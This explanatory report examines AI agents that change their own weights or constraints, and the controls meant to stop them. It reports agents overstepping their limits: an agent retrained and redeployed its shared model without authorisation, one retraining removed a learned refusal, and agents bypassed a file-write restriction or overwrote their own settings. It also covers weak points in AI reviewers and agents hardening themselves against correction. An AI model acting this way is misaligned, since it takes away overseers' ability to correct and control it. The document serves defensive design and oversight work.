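Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment with such an agent. Irregular, an AI security company, ran two instances of one open-weight model, both loading the same weights. One powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

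The application initially scored 0% on a reserved set of kelp queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the weights and the deployment path. The agent traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model, and deployed the new version to both the application and future instances of itself.

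In a further test, an agent retrained the model, which removed a refusal the model had learned. In another, the retrained model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

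Irregular gave the agent every permission it needed, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in ordinary companies. The agent was careless, but the experiment doesn't show that it wanted to remove a constraint, since fine-tuning is a normal way to repair a model that gives wrong answers. The permissions were plausible, though. OWASP, a software security organisation, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that coding agents with full developer permissions and automatic approval can write to any file and change the configuration of the systems that build software.

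Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model and how the result is evaluated and approved. Training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering steps, yet together produce a lasting change that nobody has authorised. Removing the training tools would not be enough, because the model that Fan and colleagues tested edited its own weights without any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating weight-level self-modification as out of scope for current production systems.

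### Write access and signed weights

A less drastic policy is to let an agent read the weights and train a copy, but not replace the version in service. A developer can enforce this by digitally signing a hash of the approved weight file with a secret key. The server checks signatures with the matching public key and loads only files that have a valid signature. Irregular's agent could still have trained a new model on such a system, but the server would not have loaded it.

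A signature proves that the keyholder approved a file, but not that the model is safe. It has to cover any adapters and filter settings as well as the main weight file. Old signatures remain valid, so an agent could restore a version from before a safety fix unless the server rejects outdated versions.

The signature check itself needs protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies computer scientist James Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every access to a resource. Nobody should be able to bypass the monitor, the programs it governs should not be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough to verify. A rule in a model's prompt fails all three, because the model may ignore it and other text in the prompt may override it.

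Checks outside the model can fail too. The paper tested three commercial coding agents, one of which had a file tool that refused to write outside a permitted folder. In all five runs with a real model, that agent wrote the file with a different tool. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also overwrite their own settings, although the tests didn't establish that the changed settings would take effect. Locking a model's weights file is therefore not enough if an agent can edit the setting that determines which file the server loads. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers doubt better security controls alone will keep agents within their limits.

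### Proposing and approving changes

Many companies don't let the employee who requests a payment approve it. The same principle, called separation of duties, can apply to a model's updates. No part of the system that an update can alter should both propose and approve a change.

Luo and colleagues recommend giving the updater only the permissions it needs for the current experiment. A separately controlled deployment service keeps the emergency stops and the authority to approve new versions. Each proposal comes with a record of the model that generated it, the data, the evaluator version, the test results and the decision. The evaluator can still make mistakes, but no single set of permissions lets anyone secretly rewrite both the update and everything meant to check it.

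Several recent agents work this way, although they revise their software or instructions instead of their weights. *Exo* (2026) lets an agent edit one layer of code but protects the layer beneath it, and a guardian controls whether edited code becomes active. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own software but can't access the programs that score its work. If a change brings a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent can revise its operating rules but can't edit the evaluator, the gate or the record of approved revisions. The paper assumes that the agent isn't trying to bypass these limits, for example by manipulating the evaluator or storing its changes elsewhere.

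The approver can also be an AI model. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, a separate Codex agent can decide whether to allow it. OpenAI explains that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. But the separation is only partial. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that AI reviewers read text that the agent controls, and that one reviewer's verdicts went into a file the agent could write. The paper didn't test whether an agent could use either weakness to get a harmful action approved.

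Two roles are even less separate when they share weights. If the model in Irregular's experiment had also served as the reviewer, the agent's update would have replaced the reviewer too.

### What travels with a copy

All these controls apply only on computers the developer runs. Someone who downloads or steals the weights gets them as trained, without the safeguards around them. A thief who copied the weights that Claude Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 would face fewer safeguards than Mythos's approved users do.

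| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | What removes it from the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | A small amount of fine-tuning |
| Frozen layers or a certified region | The weights do, but the limit on training doesn't | Training without the limit |
| Separate classifier or monitor | No | Nothing needed |
| Update gate | No | Nothing needed |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Yes, as a gap in what the model knows | Supplying the missing knowledge |

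A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but people who download both can choose not to run the classifier. Trained refusals have an advantage here because they protect against anyone who uses the weights without modifying them. The refusals do little against someone determined to remove them, which Qi and colleagues did with ten training examples.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may last longer than training the model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data makes the safeguards in open-weight models resistant to tampering. Fine-tuning can quickly make a model willing to share what it knows, but teaching it something it never learned takes more work. Someone who already has the missing material can still train the model on it or paste it into a prompt. Filtering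 also works poorly for constraints that don't depend on specialised knowledge. For example, a model that can write ordinary software already knows much of what it would need to write malicious software.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has a copy can change its constraints. If the developer later finds a gap in the model's refusals, they can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have.

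### When the constraint itself is wrong

Restricting who can change a safeguard doesn't make the safeguard correct. The agent in *Infinity Machine* couldn't change how the system graded its work, but two of the verifiers its operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before the operator fixed them. If nobody had been able to change the verifiers, the flaws would have been permanent.

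Protecting an agent against change can also make it harder for the people in charge to correct it. Wang and colleagues warn that if a self-modifying agent hardens itself against future updates in pursuit of its objective, corrective feedback becomes "toothless". *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a mild case in a coding agent that develops its own core software. The deletion of nearly all the agent's uncommitted work triggered a rescue mechanism before an operator reset. Rescuing lost work is useful, but a mechanism that preserves an agent's current state could also hinder an operator who wants to change that state. *Ouroboros* concludes that the agent's own recovery mechanisms may evolve, but that the operator's power to halt, replace or roll back the system must remain separate from them.

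A constraint that was right at first can also go out of date, which is why Vassilev recommends continually updating guardrails. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to pick up objects. At first it mostly misses, so checking whether the object has left the table is enough. Later the robot lifts objects quickly but damages some by squeezing too hard. Adding a force measurement improves the check without changing its purpose, which was always to reward a secure lift without damage. Redefining success to favour speed despite the damage would change that purpose. Luo and colleagues propose that every revision of an evaluator state which requirements stay the same and which previously missed failures it now detects.

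The distinction is useful for chatbots. Teaching a classifier to recognise a new disguise for weapons requests improves the measurement, while deciding to allow some of those requests changes the constraint. A developer could make the first kind of amendment routinely and require a much harder process for the second. Some amendments are hard to categorise, such as Anthropic's loosening of its biology classifier in August, which arguably did both.

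*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. To catch this, Luo and colleagues recommend keeping the same set of examples, covering old and new kinds of failure, across versions of the evaluator.

### A slow route or none

Several proposals would prevent a system from amending certain constraints. *Countermind* (2025), a design for a language-model security system, places core policies and principles in read-only areas and exempts protected layers of the model from any self-modification. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that critical constraints belong outside the optimisation process, much as hardware prevents programs from writing to protected memory. The argument for this is strong, because a constraint that the system can rewrite restrains it only until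 the system rewrites it. But this argument gives no reason to stop people from amending the constraint.

The case for preventing people, too, from amending the constraint is that any way to amend it is also a way to attack it. Someone could steal the keys, or threaten or deceive the keyholders, and a capable model could try to persuade them. A developer under commercial pressure might also approve many small exceptions, each reasonable, until little of the constraint remained. If nobody could amend it, the public wouldn't have to trust the developer's future managers.

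Whether a constraint should be amendable depends on how much harm an abuse of the amendment process could do. Suppose a constraint has a flaw that causes one unit of harm a month, and a slow amendment process takes three months to correct it. Over ten years, the process prevents 117 units of harm. If it also has a 0.1% chance of being abused each year, or about 1% over the ten years, then forbidding amendment is better only if a single abuse would cause more than about 11,700 units of harm, as much as the flaw would cause in 975 years. Abuse is unlikely to be that much worse than the flaw for most constraints on a chatbot, such as a rule about medical advice, but it might be for a constraint on help with weapons that could kill millions.

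This calculation overstates the case for banning amendments, because it assumes that a ban removes all risk of abuse. Whoever controls the servers can still shut the system down and start another one without the constraint. If the constraint causes enough trouble, they have a reason to do so, and they may discard other safeguards along with it. A ban may therefore prevent only the changes that would have gone through review.

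A slow, authorised route with different rules for tightening and loosening is better in most cases. Shao and colleagues recommend that any attempt to modify a safety constraint trigger human review, and that the system keep a permanent log of self-modifications and a tested way to return to a safe version. A developer could add a block quickly but require a waiting period before removing one, so that other people have time to object. Mistaken blocks also do harm, but users usually notice and complain about them. Developers don't need a fast way to loosen the constraint in an emergency, because the operator can halt the model during the review. In *Ouroboros*, a panic command stops all the agent's processes before the agent can handle the command.

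The developer can also require several people to approve an amendment. Suppose five people hold keys, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If any one key is enough to amend the constraint, the chance that a thief can do so is 9.6% a year. If an amendment needs three keys, and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. The developer could still make corrections after losing two keys, but after losing three, nobody could amend the constraint.

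The weak point in this arrangement is the keyholders' independence, because an employer or a government could pressure all five at once. The rule that sets how many keys are required also needs at least as much protection as the constraint. Otherwise, someone with a single stolen key could lower the requirement to one and then remove or rewrite the constraint.
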